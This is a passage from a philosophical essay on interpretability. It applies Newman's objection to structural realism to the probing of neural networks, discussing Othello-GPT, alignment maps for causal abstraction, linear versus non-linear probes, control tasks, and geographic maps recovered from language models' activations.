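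To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher chooses an alignment map, a reversible function φ that turns each activation into a new list of numbers. Some of these numbers are supposed to hold the result for the left pair and others the result for the right pair. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, such as AABC and ABCC. The correct answer to AABC is "no", because only its left pair is equal. The researcher replaces the left-pair numbers from the AABC run with those from the ABCC run, converts the list back into an activation with φ⁻¹, and runs the remaining layers. The left pair of ABCC is unequal, so the algorithm would now have two unequal pairs and output "yes", and the researcher checks whether the network does too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

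Sutter and colleagues prove that for any algorithm and any network, some alignment map makes the agreement perfect, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and enough numbers in each layer to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
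- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs φ in two stages. Inputs produce only countably many activations, while the real numbers are uncountable, so φ can give each of these activations a new list in which every number is unique to that activation. Any one of the numbers then identifies the whole input, like a serial number. The number assigned to the left pair is therefore enough to look up whether the left pair was equal.

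A swap produces a mixed list, with one number from one input and the rest from another. These numbers determine what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and φ⁻¹ sends the mixed list to an activation from which the remaining layers produce that answer. There are always enough such activations, because if one activation leads to a given answer, so do the uncountably many activations sufficiently close to it. In effect, φ contains a table of the algorithm's answers to every swap.

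Sutter and colleagues don't cite Newman, but their construction resembles his. In both cases, we choose the matching after seeing the target structure, so it cannot fail. Their result is stronger in one way, because it also covers what happens when a researcher intervenes. If Othello-GPT meets their assumptions, then in this unrestricted sense it implements both an algorithm that tracks the board and one that looks up the answer without tracking it, as long as both algorithms give the same answers as the network.

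### Experiments with trained and untrained networks

Even if φ exists, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map and tested them on held-out data. For the first, they left the activations unchanged and looked for individual neurons that carried each result. The second was linear, and the third was a non-linear network designed to be reversible.

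The network for the task with two pairs had three layers of 16 numbers and was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, agreement with the two-pair algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect at every layer. The drop might suggest that the network no longer kept the two results in the third layer, but it appeared only with linear maps. The most flexible maps achieved over 80% agreement on networks with random weights, where guessing would achieve about 50%.

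These untrained networks fall outside the theorem because they don't solve the task. Their results suggest that a flexible map can itself supply much of the competence. The effect was more dramatic in language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Given a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model had to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which name is repeated and answers with the other. Only the models with 160 million weights or more learned the task, yet non-linear maps achieved 100% agreement on untrained models of every size.

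Another experiment used networks whose method the researchers already knew. Let A, B and C each state that the two items in one of three pairs are equal. The task is to determine whether "(A and B) or (B and C)" is true. This is logically equivalent to "B and (A or C)", but the intermediate steps are different. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first set of steps and another to use the second, then tested each network for both sets. The table gives approximate agreement at the second layer.

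| Steps the network learned | Steps tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | 100% | 100% |
| (A and B) or (B and C) | B and (A or C) | 75% | 100% |
| B and (A or C) | B and (A or C) | 100% | 100% |
| B and (A or C) | (A and B) or (B and C) | 65% | 100% |

Here there is a right answer, which the linear maps find and the non-linear maps miss. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that unrestricted maps are a practical problem. Linear maps might not do as well on a network that learned its method without this special training, which pushed each intermediate result into particular neurons.

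Two other results count against the idea that flexible maps can find anything. One algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first item and computes the answer from there. The theorem covers this algorithm, but agreement stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The non-linear map couldn't get above 55% even on its own training examples when there were 1,280,000 of them, but it reached over 99% when there were only 1,000. This suggests that the map was too small to learn the enormous table the proof requires.

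The language-model result also depended on using the same names in the training and test sentences, though the sentences themselves differed. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained 410-million-weight model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still agreed perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. A demanding test on new cases can therefore sometimes reveal that the map, rather than the network, is doing the computation, even when the map isn't limited to weighted sums.

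### The deflationary conclusion

Someone who thinks that probing yields only a description can pose a dilemma for the realist who claims that Othello-GPT has the structure of an Othello board. Either any relation among the activations can count as part of that structure, or only some can. If any relation can count, the claim follows from the network's correct play and the distinctness of its states. We could have asserted it before anyone trained a probe, and it would be just as true of a network that worked from an enormous lookup table. If only some relations can count, everything interesting in the claim comes from the restriction on which ones do, and that restriction isn't structural.

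The realist can't answer the objection by adding "and the relation must be a simple one" to the structural description. The Ramsey sentence would replace "simple" with a variable too, and we could then choose a set of relations to count as the simple ones. To prevent this, the realist has to give "simple" a definite meaning, such as "computable by adding up these numbers with fixed weights". This is a claim about particular operations on particular numbers, which goes beyond the pattern the network shares with the board.

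Content realism faces the same objection if it relies on structure alone. By Newman's construction, a network's activations share a structure with anything that has as many states, even a railway timetable. Sharing a structure with Othello is therefore not enough to make the activations about Othello. Some further fact would also be needed, for instance that the network's success depends on the match.

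On this view, we should report that the network predicts legal moves, that a particular kind of probe recovers the board from new games with a measured error, and that specific edits change the predictions in specific ways. Adding that the network really has the structure of the board would give us nothing more to test.

The argument is weakest in its treatment of restrictions. None of the proofs guarantees that a linear probe will reach 99.6% on new games, and a linear probe using the labels "black" and "white" didn't. A deflationist has to treat this as a fact about what weighted sums can extract, with no special bearing on what the network is like, and has to explain why it makes no difference that the network itself uses weighted sums. But the realist also needs an argument for favouring linear maps. Sutter and colleagues noticed that linear maps became more successful during training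 roughly as the language model's own performance improved, while the most flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start. They took this as an intuitive reason to favour linear maps, but admit that they cannot justify the intuition formally.

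## The case for realism about structure

Newman's proof depends on counting any set of pairs as a relation. On that definition, every large enough collection has every structure, and a realist about Othello-GPT has claimed almost nothing. The realist can reply that they meant only particular relations. They meant, for example, that a weighted sum of the activations separates "mine" from "yours" on nearly every board. That claim could easily have been false, and the same claim about "black" and "white" is false.

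The deflationist answered that everything interesting now depends on the restriction to weighted sums, which isn't a structural fact. The realist can grant this. Russell had to rely on structure alone because he thought we could know nothing else about physical objects, but nobody thinks this about neural networks. The realist will find it harder to show that the restriction picks out relations the network uses, rather than ones that merely suit the researcher.

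### Real relations and natural properties

Newman considered two restrictions himself, as Votsis explains in *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories*. One would admit only "real" relations and exclude "fictitious" ones, whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between. The relation that links the teapot to the Moon and Lake Geneva is fictitious. But if we know only the structure of physical relations, we can't tell the real ones from the fictitious ones. The other restriction would admit only important relations, but Newman thought we couldn't compare their importance if we knew only their structure. Russell soon wrote to Newman and admitted that he had been wrong to say we can know only structure.

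In 1928 Carnap proposed his own restriction, allowing only "founded" relations, those that correspond to natural relations people can experience, such as remembering one experience as similar to another. He couldn't define foundedness and suggested treating it as a basic concept of logic, because every system of knowledge would need it. Bueno and Meier (2019), in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, reply that generality doesn't make a concept logical, and that a logical concept would apply in every situation and so couldn't rule any out. They treat founded relations as empirical and accept that this means giving up pure structuralism. For a network, requiring that relations can be experienced excludes very little, because a researcher can record all the activations and compute any manageable function of them.

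David Lewis's notion of a natural property is more useful here. According to MacBride's *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics* (2021), Lewis admired Carnap's passage on founded relations. On Lewis's view, things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties give things their causal powers. A property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects it to the perfectly natural ones. Green is fairly natural. "Grue", a property invented by Nelson Goodman, is much less so: a thing is grue if it is green and someone examined it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody did.

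Goodman thought we call green natural only because we are used to classifying things that way. Othello-GPT offers a test of this idea. A disc is "black" if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and it is "mine" if it is black on Black's turn or white on White's, so each term looks like grue to someone who starts with the other pair. People are used to the colours, which are what they see on the board, yet a weighted sum of the network's activations predicts "mine" and "yours" far better than it predicts the colours. Our habits therefore don't explain why "mine" and "yours" are more natural for this network. Lewis answered Goodman by appealing to common sense, but common sense is little help in deciding which properties of a list of 512 activations are natural.

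In *Ramseyfication and Theoretical Content* (2006), Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi consider limiting Ramsey sentences to natural, intrinsic, qualitative or causal properties. A qualitative property concerns what a thing is like, so "being identical to a or b" doesn't count. They conclude that the restriction to qualitative properties is too weak. If every object has a unique combination of qualities, we can pick out any set of objects by listing their combinations. In the toy network for the three-square strip, only p and q have the property "having the numbers (0.1, 0.7) or (0.5, 0.2)", which is qualitative. As long as different inputs produce different activations, every set of activations has a qualitative property that all and only its members share, and Newman's construction works again.

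Restricting the Ramsey sentence to natural properties would block the construction. But Melia and Saatsi worry that a property physicists consider natural may turn out to be a mixture of several others. A Ramsey sentence that relied on it would not survive the change of theory, and surviving such changes was the main attraction of structural realism. Melia and Saatsi also suggest saving the Ramsey sentence with notions such as causal significance. Demopoulos objected that theories can make significant claims about relations that aren't natural, so a theory and its Ramsey sentence would still differ (as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

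### Dewar's argument

Neil Dewar argues in *Ramsey Equivalence* (2017) that a restriction would not save the Ramsey sentence, even if structural realists were entitled to one. Most philosophers have assumed that it would. If a theory's Ramsey sentence captures its structure, then two theories have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences are logically equivalent. Dewar tests whether this criterion gives sensible results.

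Suppose we choose which properties "there is some property" can range over. The theories "something is occupied" and "something is not empty" differ only in vocabulary if "empty" means "not occupied". Their Ramsey sentences are "there is an allowed property that something has" and "there is an allowed property that something lacks". If the only allowed property is one that everything has, the first sentence is true and the second is false. The restriction is therefore too strict, because it assigns different structures to two wordings of the same theory.

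The natural remedy is to allow every property that can be defined from those already allowed. Allowing "occupied" then also allows "empty", and the two Ramsey sentences agree. But if we place no limits on definitions, we can define any set by listing its members or their unique qualities, and Newman's problem returns. Even with limits, the verdicts become too lenient. If both terms in "every electron has charge" are theoretical, its Ramsey sentence is "there are allowed properties X and Y such that everything with X has Y". We can make this true by choosing the same property for X and Y, so it is equivalent to the Ramsey sentence of a theory that makes no claim at all, such as "everything either has charge or doesn't". Relaxing the restriction would make the verdicts even more lenient, while tightening it would make the "occupied" and "empty" Ramsey sentences disagree again.

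Dewar doesn't conclude that structural realism is false. He suggests giving up the search for a sentence that expresses a theory's structure, and specifying instead when two theories have the same structure. A plausible condition is that each theory can be translated into the other so that translating there and back returns the original.

For Othello-GPT, Dewar's condition would remove a distinction the realist wants to keep. Given whose turn it is, we can translate any description in terms of "black" and "white" into one in terms of "mine" and "yours", and back. The condition therefore gives the two descriptions the same structure, but linear probes do far better with one than with the other. In physics, it is an advantage if a structure survives a change of vocabulary. With a network, we also want to know how that particular system encodes the board, and descriptions that are equivalent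 as accounts of Othello can differ as accounts of the encoding.

### Relations that can be named

A realist about networks doesn't need a Ramsey sentence. A researcher can read every weight and activation in Othello-GPT, and so can specify the relation instead of saying only that one exists. For example, subtracting the weights that a linear probe uses for "yours" on E6 from the 512 weights it uses for "mine" gives a list, w, that anyone can print out. The claim is then that, when there is a disc on E6, the weighted sum w · x of the activation x is above a certain constant if the disc belongs to the current player and below it otherwise.

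Specifying the relation by a probe's printed weights removes the part of Newman's objection that made structural claims almost empty, because the weights can be tested on new activations. The relation isn't fictitious in Newman's sense either, since the weights determine how to classify activations that nobody has recorded yet, while a bare list of pairs covers only what is on the list.

However, we can also name an arbitrary relation if we write a long enough rule. The maps Sutter and colleagues construct in their proof cover every possible input, so they aren't just finite lists, yet we can use them to attribute almost any algorithm to a network. Naming a relation makes the claim about it definite, but the realist still has to explain why this relation belongs to the network's structure and others don't. Naming a relation also doesn't answer Newman's objection as an argument about content,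 because two systems can share a named structure without either being about the other.

### How much a flat boundary rules out

We can measure how demanding the restriction to weighted sums is. There are 2^N ways to label each of N activations "mine" or "not mine". If any set of activations may count as a property, as Newman assumed, every labelling matches some property. In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many of these labellings a flat boundary can match.

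In two dimensions, the boundary is a line through the origin. If we rotate the line through a full turn, keeping track of which side counts as "mine", it passes over each point twice. One label changes each time, so the line can produce 2N labellings of N points. This is all four possible labellings for two points, but only eight out of 16 for four points and 20 out of 1,024 for ten.

In d dimensions, call the number of labellings C(N, d). Suppose we add one more point. Every old labelling can be extended by giving the new point at least one of the two labels. It can be extended with either label if some boundary that produces it can pass through the new point. Requiring the boundary to pass through that point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(N, d − 1) of the labellings. Therefore C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1), and the solution is

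C(N, d) = 2 × [the sum of (N − 1 choose k) for k from 0 to d − 1].

The table gives the share of labellings that a boundary through the origin can produce in 512 dimensions.

| Number of activations | Share of labellings |
|---|---|
| 512 or fewer | all |
| 1,024 | half |
| 1,100 | about 1% |
| 1,200 | about one in 6 million |
| 10,000 | fewer than one in 10^2,000 |

The last figure would still hold if the boundary mislabeled 40 of the 10,000 activations, the same 0.4% error rate as the best linear probe. Probes may also add a constant, so the boundary need not pass through the origin, but this is only equivalent to adding one dimension.

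A perfect fit by a linear probe on 500 activations shows nothing if the activations are linearly independent lists of 512 numbers, because a probe could then fit any labels. For example, given such activations for 500 cities, some weighted sums would give exactly the right latitudes and longitudes, while others would exactly fit a false map that puts Paris in the Pacific. With tens of thousands of game positions, a good fit is no longer guaranteed. Testing on new games provides a second safeguard, because if the labels were coin tosses, a probe with fixed weights would get about half of the new ones right, however many dimensions it had.

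Cover's formula assumes that the points are in general position, which here means that no group of 512 or fewer is linearly dependent. In the plane, this means no two points may lie on the same line through the origin. The points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) break this rule, and a boundary through the origin can label them in only two ways, although the formula gives six. Real activations are rarely scattered so freely, because a network computes them all with the same weights, similar games tend to produce similar activations, and much of the variation may lie in relatively few directions. Even when no group is exactly dependent, a boundary that relies on tiny differences between nearly dependent points is unlikely to work on new games.

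Dependence only lowers the number of possible labellings, so it makes a good fit to random labels even less likely. But board labels aren't random, so the realist needs a tougher comparison than random labels. Both the board labels and the activations depend on the moves, so a weighted sum of activations may predict the labels quite well without much help from training. In the 2022 study, a linear probe for the colours got 72% of squares right on the untrained copy of Othello-GPT and 80% on the trained network.

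### Control tasks

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task for probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

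| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Non-linear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real labels, but the non-linear probe does nearly as well on nonsense labels, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the nonsense labels right. A few hundred common words make up much of any English text, and a layer of about a thousand numbers is large enough for a linear probe to learn a label for each of them. Limiting probes to weighted sums therefore doesn't guarantee that they find only what the network has organised. Layers can also rank differently on accuracy and selectivity. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first but substantially higher selectivity.

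To copy the method for Othello, we would have to make the random labels depend on something that recurs, such as the last two moves. If every position had its own random label, a probe would fail on new games because it had never seen most of the positions. Even with recurring labels, the control would test for memorisation. The more serious worry about non-linear probes of Othello-GPT is that the probe may complete a calculation that the network had only begun, and the control wouldn't test for that.

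### Conditions for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg combine several restrictions in their 2025 definition of a world model. Their diagram has two rows. For Othello-GPT, the top row runs from the list of moves (X) to the activations at some layer (Z) to the predicted next moves (Y). The bottom row runs from the world (W), which is the game on the board, to a simplified copy (M), such as a list of 64 labels. An arrow from W up to X represents writing down the moves, and an arrow from Z down to M represents the probe.

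There are two ways to get from the world to the labels. Someone could look at the board and label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", or they could write down the moves, run the network on them as far as the chosen layer and apply the probe to the activations. The activations contain a world model if both ways give the same labels, at least to a good approximation. In symbols, φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, where φ₁ is labelling the squares by looking at the board, α is writing down the moves, f₁ is the first part of the network and g is the probe.

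Both φ₁ and g must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. If g could be anything, its success would show only that the moves determine the board and that the network hasn't destroyed the information. Choosing the classes beforehand also rules out Newman's construction, which builds the matching after seeing the target.

Three further conditions exclude cases that fit the diagram but aren't interesting.

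A world model is "learned" only if no comparably simple function of the input would give the same labels. This excludes cases in which the data already contained the model. Word co-occurrence counts, for instance, already contain a rough linear map of some geography. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give another example, in which a network receives successive readings of a pendulum's angle. The pendulum's state consists of two numbers, angle and speed. Under mild conditions, a theorem by Floris Takens guarantees that any five successive readings contain a smooth copy of that state. If we find such a copy in the activations, the network may only have passed on its input. Othello-GPT's world model appears to count as learned, since Garg's predictor, which used simple facts about each square's history, was right only about 80% of the time.

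"Comparably simple" is hard to judge when the input and the activations differ greatly in size. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest checking whether the probe would also succeed on a random function of the input. They credit the idea to Hewitt and Liang, but Hewitt and Liang kept the network and randomised the labels. The suggested test randomises the network instead, as does the comparison with an untrained Othello-GPT.

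The model is "emergent" only if no simple function of the output would give the same labels. The word does not refer here to sudden appearance during training. The condition excludes cases in which the task itself requires the model. If we train a network to report whether a review is favourable, we should expect to find that information inside it. Othello-GPT probably meets this condition too, because its task is to predict moves, and different boards can permit the same moves. Confirming this would require training a linear probe on the network's scores for all 60 moves, since the scores might carry more information than which moves are legal.

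The model is "causal" if the rest of the network's computation depends on it. If half of an activation contained a perfect copy of the board but later layers read only the other half, a probe would find the board even though it had no effect on the output. The strongest version of the condition requires the labels in M to determine the output completely, while a weaker version requires them to determine some aspect of it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate the weaker version with a network trained to continue Amazon reviews one character at a time. One neuron tracked whether the review was favourable, and researchers could make the continuation positive or negative by fixing the neuron's value, although it didn't determine the exact words. To check this condition, a researcher has to intervene on the activations.

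A network that plays from an enormous lookup table could behave perfectly without satisfying this definition, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg intend. They point out that a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and that calling this a model of the game would be unhelpful. The deflationist complained that a Ramsey sentence couldn't distinguish a board from a lookup table. This definition can distinguish them if the researcher chooses the simple functions well, but it doesn't specify which functions to use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg mention single neurons, linear functions and small non-linear networks as options, and the same activation could contain a world model under one option but not another.

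### Why weighted sums?

The best argument for restricting probes to weighted sums is that the network's own neurons use them, so a single neuron in the next layer can respond directly to whatever a linear probe can read. If only a complicated function separates "mine" from "yours" on square E6, the network must compute more before any neuron can respond to the difference. So the restriction reflects which facts are readily available to the rest of the network, and this availability doesn't depend on anyone training a probe. The restriction also resembles Lewis's idea that natural properties are the ones that give things their causal powers.

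The argument supports a difference of degree more than a sharp line between linear and non-linear. No weighted sum can reproduce a disc's colour, m × t, from its owner m (+1 for "mine", −1 for "yours") and the player to move t (+1 for Black, −1 for White). But two neurons and one further sum can, and they also handle empty squares if we set m to 0 there:

m × t = max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t) − 1.

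When m and t are equal, one of the neurons gives 2 and the total is 1. When they are opposite, both give 0 and the total is −1. For an empty square, the total is 0. A single layer of a GPT-type network contains many such neurons, so Othello-GPT could easily have made "black" and "white" linearly readable. Since linear probes read the colours poorly even at the best layer, training evidently didn't produce this step. This tells us something about the network, but it would be odd to say that "mine" is part of its real structure while "black", which two more neurons would make linearly readable, is purely our invention.

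A realist could say instead that a relation belongs to the network's structure to the extent that the remaining layers could compute it easily. "Mine" is then very natural for Othello-GPT, "black" slightly less so, and a relation that requires a table of every possible game hardly natural at all. This parallels Lewis's chains of definitions, except that we can count neurons and layers. The scale wouldn't depend on who was studying the network, though it would depend on the type of network. One that could multiply its activations directly could compute "black" as easily as "mine". But nobody has shown where on the scale a relation should stop counting as structure, and a large enough network could compute very complicated relations. GPT-type networks also rescale their activations and multiply some of them together when they combine information from different moves, so even their next step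 isn't just a weighted sum.

Linearity also doesn't determine which weighted sums to single out. If the activations have a direction for "mine" on E6 and another for "mine" on F6, any mixture of the two is also a weighted sum. A neuron can read a mixture of 70% E6 and 30% F6 just as easily, and a later layer might well use mixtures that correspond to whole lines of discs. Until we find out which of these sums the network uses, summarizing the board as 64 separate squares is our choice. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn that in high dimensions some linear map will probably recover some simple fact about the world that the rest of the network doesn't use.

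## Whether the structure is about the world or about the text

A content realist has even more reason to ask which structure a network uses, since activations aren't about the places on a map merely because they share its structure. The usual remedy is to require that the system exploit the match, meaning that it succeeds at its task because the match holds. Geography is a good test of this idea because a text-only language model learns about cities only from what people have written. A map found in such a model may correspond to the cities themselves or only to the way people write about them.

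### Correspondences that a system exploits

In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Shea wrote about "exploitable isomorphism", a match between internal and external relations that a system can use. The best-known example involves place cells in the rat hippocampus. Each of these neurons is most active when the rat is in one location, and cells for neighbouring places strongly excite each other, so the pattern of excitation matches the layout of the places. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain can run this network "offline" and use the strength of the connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If the connections matched the layout badly, the rat would choose worse routes.

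Shea also imagines that neurons differ slightly in colour and that, under some pairing of neurons with nearby objects, differences in hue correspond to a relation among the objects. Nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue, so this match can't explain anything the animal does.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies Shea's idea to language models and divides it into two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the internal relation, which rules out the hue of neurons. The second, success relevance, requires the system's success to depend on how closely the internal relation matches the external one. For example, distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain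 might even respond to those internal distances, but the asteroids don't affect whether the frog catches flies.

Williams's example of causal sensitivity is a study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick of how language models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" In certain layers, the model adds a particular list of numbers to the activation, which changes its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list to activations for other countries, "China" tended to become "Beijing" and "Somalia" to become "Mogadishu". Often the capital only moved up the model's ranking of possible next words, and in 37% of cases nothing changed. If the same addition changes the answer from country to capital for many countries, the network is sensitive to a relation between activations as well as to each activation separately. But this might be a relation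 between the words "Poland" and "Warsaw" that has nothing to do with the country.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a language model's internal states could mean anything beyond what people read into them. They look to the model's history and argue that training on human feedback can give it the causal connections to the world that meaning requires. Jacqueline Harding (2023) gives three criteria for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. Harding tests whether the system uses the information by changing the state and checking whether performance gets worse.

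According to Williams, Harding lets the researcher stipulate the task. This makes error easy to define. If the task is to name the right country, every wrong country is an error. But a sceptic can reply that it is an error only relative to our interests, and that we could equally well have stipulated a task about words. Williams therefore wants the system's own history to determine its task.

### The maps in Llama-2

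In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from language models. They used the base versions of Llama-2, a family of text-only models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and some smaller models from the Pythia family. They gave each model the names of places, such as "Los Angeles" or "Caspian Sea", and recorded the activation at the last token (a word or part of one) of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations.

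The table shows R² scores on held-out places for the largest Llama-2 model, measured about 60% of the way through its layers. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average position.

| Places | Number of names | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

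Non-linear probes do hardly better than linear ones, which suggests that whatever the probes find has a simple form. Larger models scored higher. The score for New York is probably low because many of the places listed are obscure, such as individual schools and housing projects.

A high probe score doesn't guarantee that the activations are arranged like a map. Suppose the model only stores which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe for latitude could then give each direction its country's latitude as a weight, such as about 46 for France and about 36 for Japan. It would put every French city at the latitude of central France and do fairly well overall, but the latitudes would come entirely from the probe's weights.

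To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with every place in one country left out, then checked where the probes put that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction. Random guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.071 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it didn't. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model has learned a spatial arrangement, while the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They admit that the model might instead store which multi-country region each place belongs to. A direction for "Europe" would help a probe to place France even if its training data included no French cities.

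The probes also worked on kinds of places that they hadn't seen in training. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out a whole category, the average error for the world rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. Asking the model for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably.

"Language Models Represent Space and Time" did not report scores for an untrained copy of the model, so it's unclear how accurately a probe could locate places from their names alone. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and a probe that detected "Iowa" could already estimate the county's location. This can't explain why the larger models beat the smaller ones on the same names, but we shouldn't attribute all of the 0.911 score to training.

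None of these scores shows that the model uses the map. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found some whose activity tracked location. When they turned off one of these in the smallest Llama-2 model, the biggest increases in prediction error on a set of Wikipedia articles were mostly at the names of regions. The largest was at the word "Europe" in a phrase describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The loss rose by 1.97, which makes the correct word about seven times less likely if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard. This is some evidence that the neuron affects the model's predictions, although it comes from the ten largest increases in error for a single neuron. It doesn't show that the model's success depends on a match with Europe itself rather than with the words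 that tend to appear near "Europe" in text.

### The map that word counts already contain

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) takes the clear layout of these maps to suggest that they go beyond statistical associations. Williams thinks a match alone doesn't justify inferring representation, because a network can match one structure as a side effect of matching another. If the statistics of place names resemble geography, a network that matches the statistics will match geography too.

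Li, Viégas and Wattenberg pointed out that counts of how often words occur near each other contain a rough map. They cite GloVe, a method that uses these counts to turn words into lists of numbers. When GloVe's inventors compared it with simple linear summaries of the same counts, the summaries did nearly as well. A language model's input is a name, not a table of counts, so the model has to learn the counts during training. It can therefore satisfy Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's condition that a world model be learned, but this doesn't settle whether it learned a map of places or of place names.

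Researchers had recovered rough maps from word counts long before Llama-2. A 2012 study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which Gurnee and Tegmark cite, found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Text can evidently carry a map of places nobody has had any contact with. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found only limited geographic information in the language models of the time. The larger models did best, and the researchers took this to suggest that models can work out geography from indirect patterns of co-occurrence.

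Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how counts become a map. They begin with a score for how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict. If Pᵢⱼ is the frequency of the pair, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words, the score is

(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

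A pair of words gets a score of 0 if the words appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they do so three times as often. Word-embedding methods such as GloVe and word2vec learn only from counts of how often words appear together. They assign each word a list of numbers. If the lists are long enough, multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives roughly the pair's score.

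For a small example, take three towns, A, B and C, equally spaced along a road. Suppose the score depends only on distance: 1 for a town with itself, ½ for neighbours, and ¼ for A and C. The squared distance between two lists is the sum of the two towns' scores with themselves, minus twice their score as a pair. This comes to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for neighbours and 1 + 1 − ½ = 1.5 for A and C. Apart from the triangle's position and orientation, these distances completely determine how the towns are arranged:

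- A = (−0.61, 0.26)
- B = (0, −0.53)
- C = (0.61, 0.26)

The first numbers are evenly spaced and follow the order of the towns along the road, so a linear probe could recover the towns' positions exactly. The method's only information about the road is how often people mention the towns together.

Karkada and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever co-occurrence depends only on distance. The main directions of variation among the word lists then follow slow waves across the region, such as a gradual change from east to west, and a linear probe can approximate the coordinates by adding up a few of these waves. To check this on real places, they calculated the waves they would expect for the 48 contiguous US states. These look similar to the patterns in word embeddings that they trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of two larger models, one of them the language model Gemma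 2 2B.

This result shows that simple counts can produce a map, but they may not account for all of Llama-2's. Karkada and colleagues judged the agreement by eye. For Gemma, they also left out the strongest pattern, because it separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. Mapping 48 states is also much easier than mapping 39,585 places. A more informative test would be to train Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on word embeddings for the same places and see how close they came to 0.911, but neither paper reports this comparison.

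Another experiment by Karkada and colleagues makes the contrast between text and world less sharp. They counted how often the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia appear near each other, then set the count for every pair of months to the chance level, which erased all the information about which months appear together. The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August", so each month's position can be recovered from words like these. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help restore it.

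The experiment was on months, but Karkada and colleagues expect a similar argument to work for places. They explain the result by a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects how often people use many words. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of networks, describes the same chain of causes, from the calendar to the text and from the text to the network. A content realist can welcome this explanation, because if one fact about the world affects thousands of word counts, a network that recovers that fact has learned more than the counts.

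However, a structure isn't necessarily about whatever caused it. Training rewards a word embedding for matching the word co-occurrence counts in a text, and would reward it just as much if the text were a novel set in an imaginary country. For these simple methods at least, the match with text seems to explain their success. A language model does more with its activations than reproduce counts, so it might rely on a match with the text or with the world.

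### Pushing cities away from their coordinates

To find out which match a model relies on, researchers have to change the activations. Chen, Gan and colleagues did this in *More than Correlation* (2023), using two models smaller than Llama-2. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude, then used the probes to edit the activations. If h is the activation for a city and L is the probe's error, each step replaces h with h − ∂L/∂h, so that the probe places the city closer to its true location. Changing the minus sign to a plus makes the probe place the city farther away.

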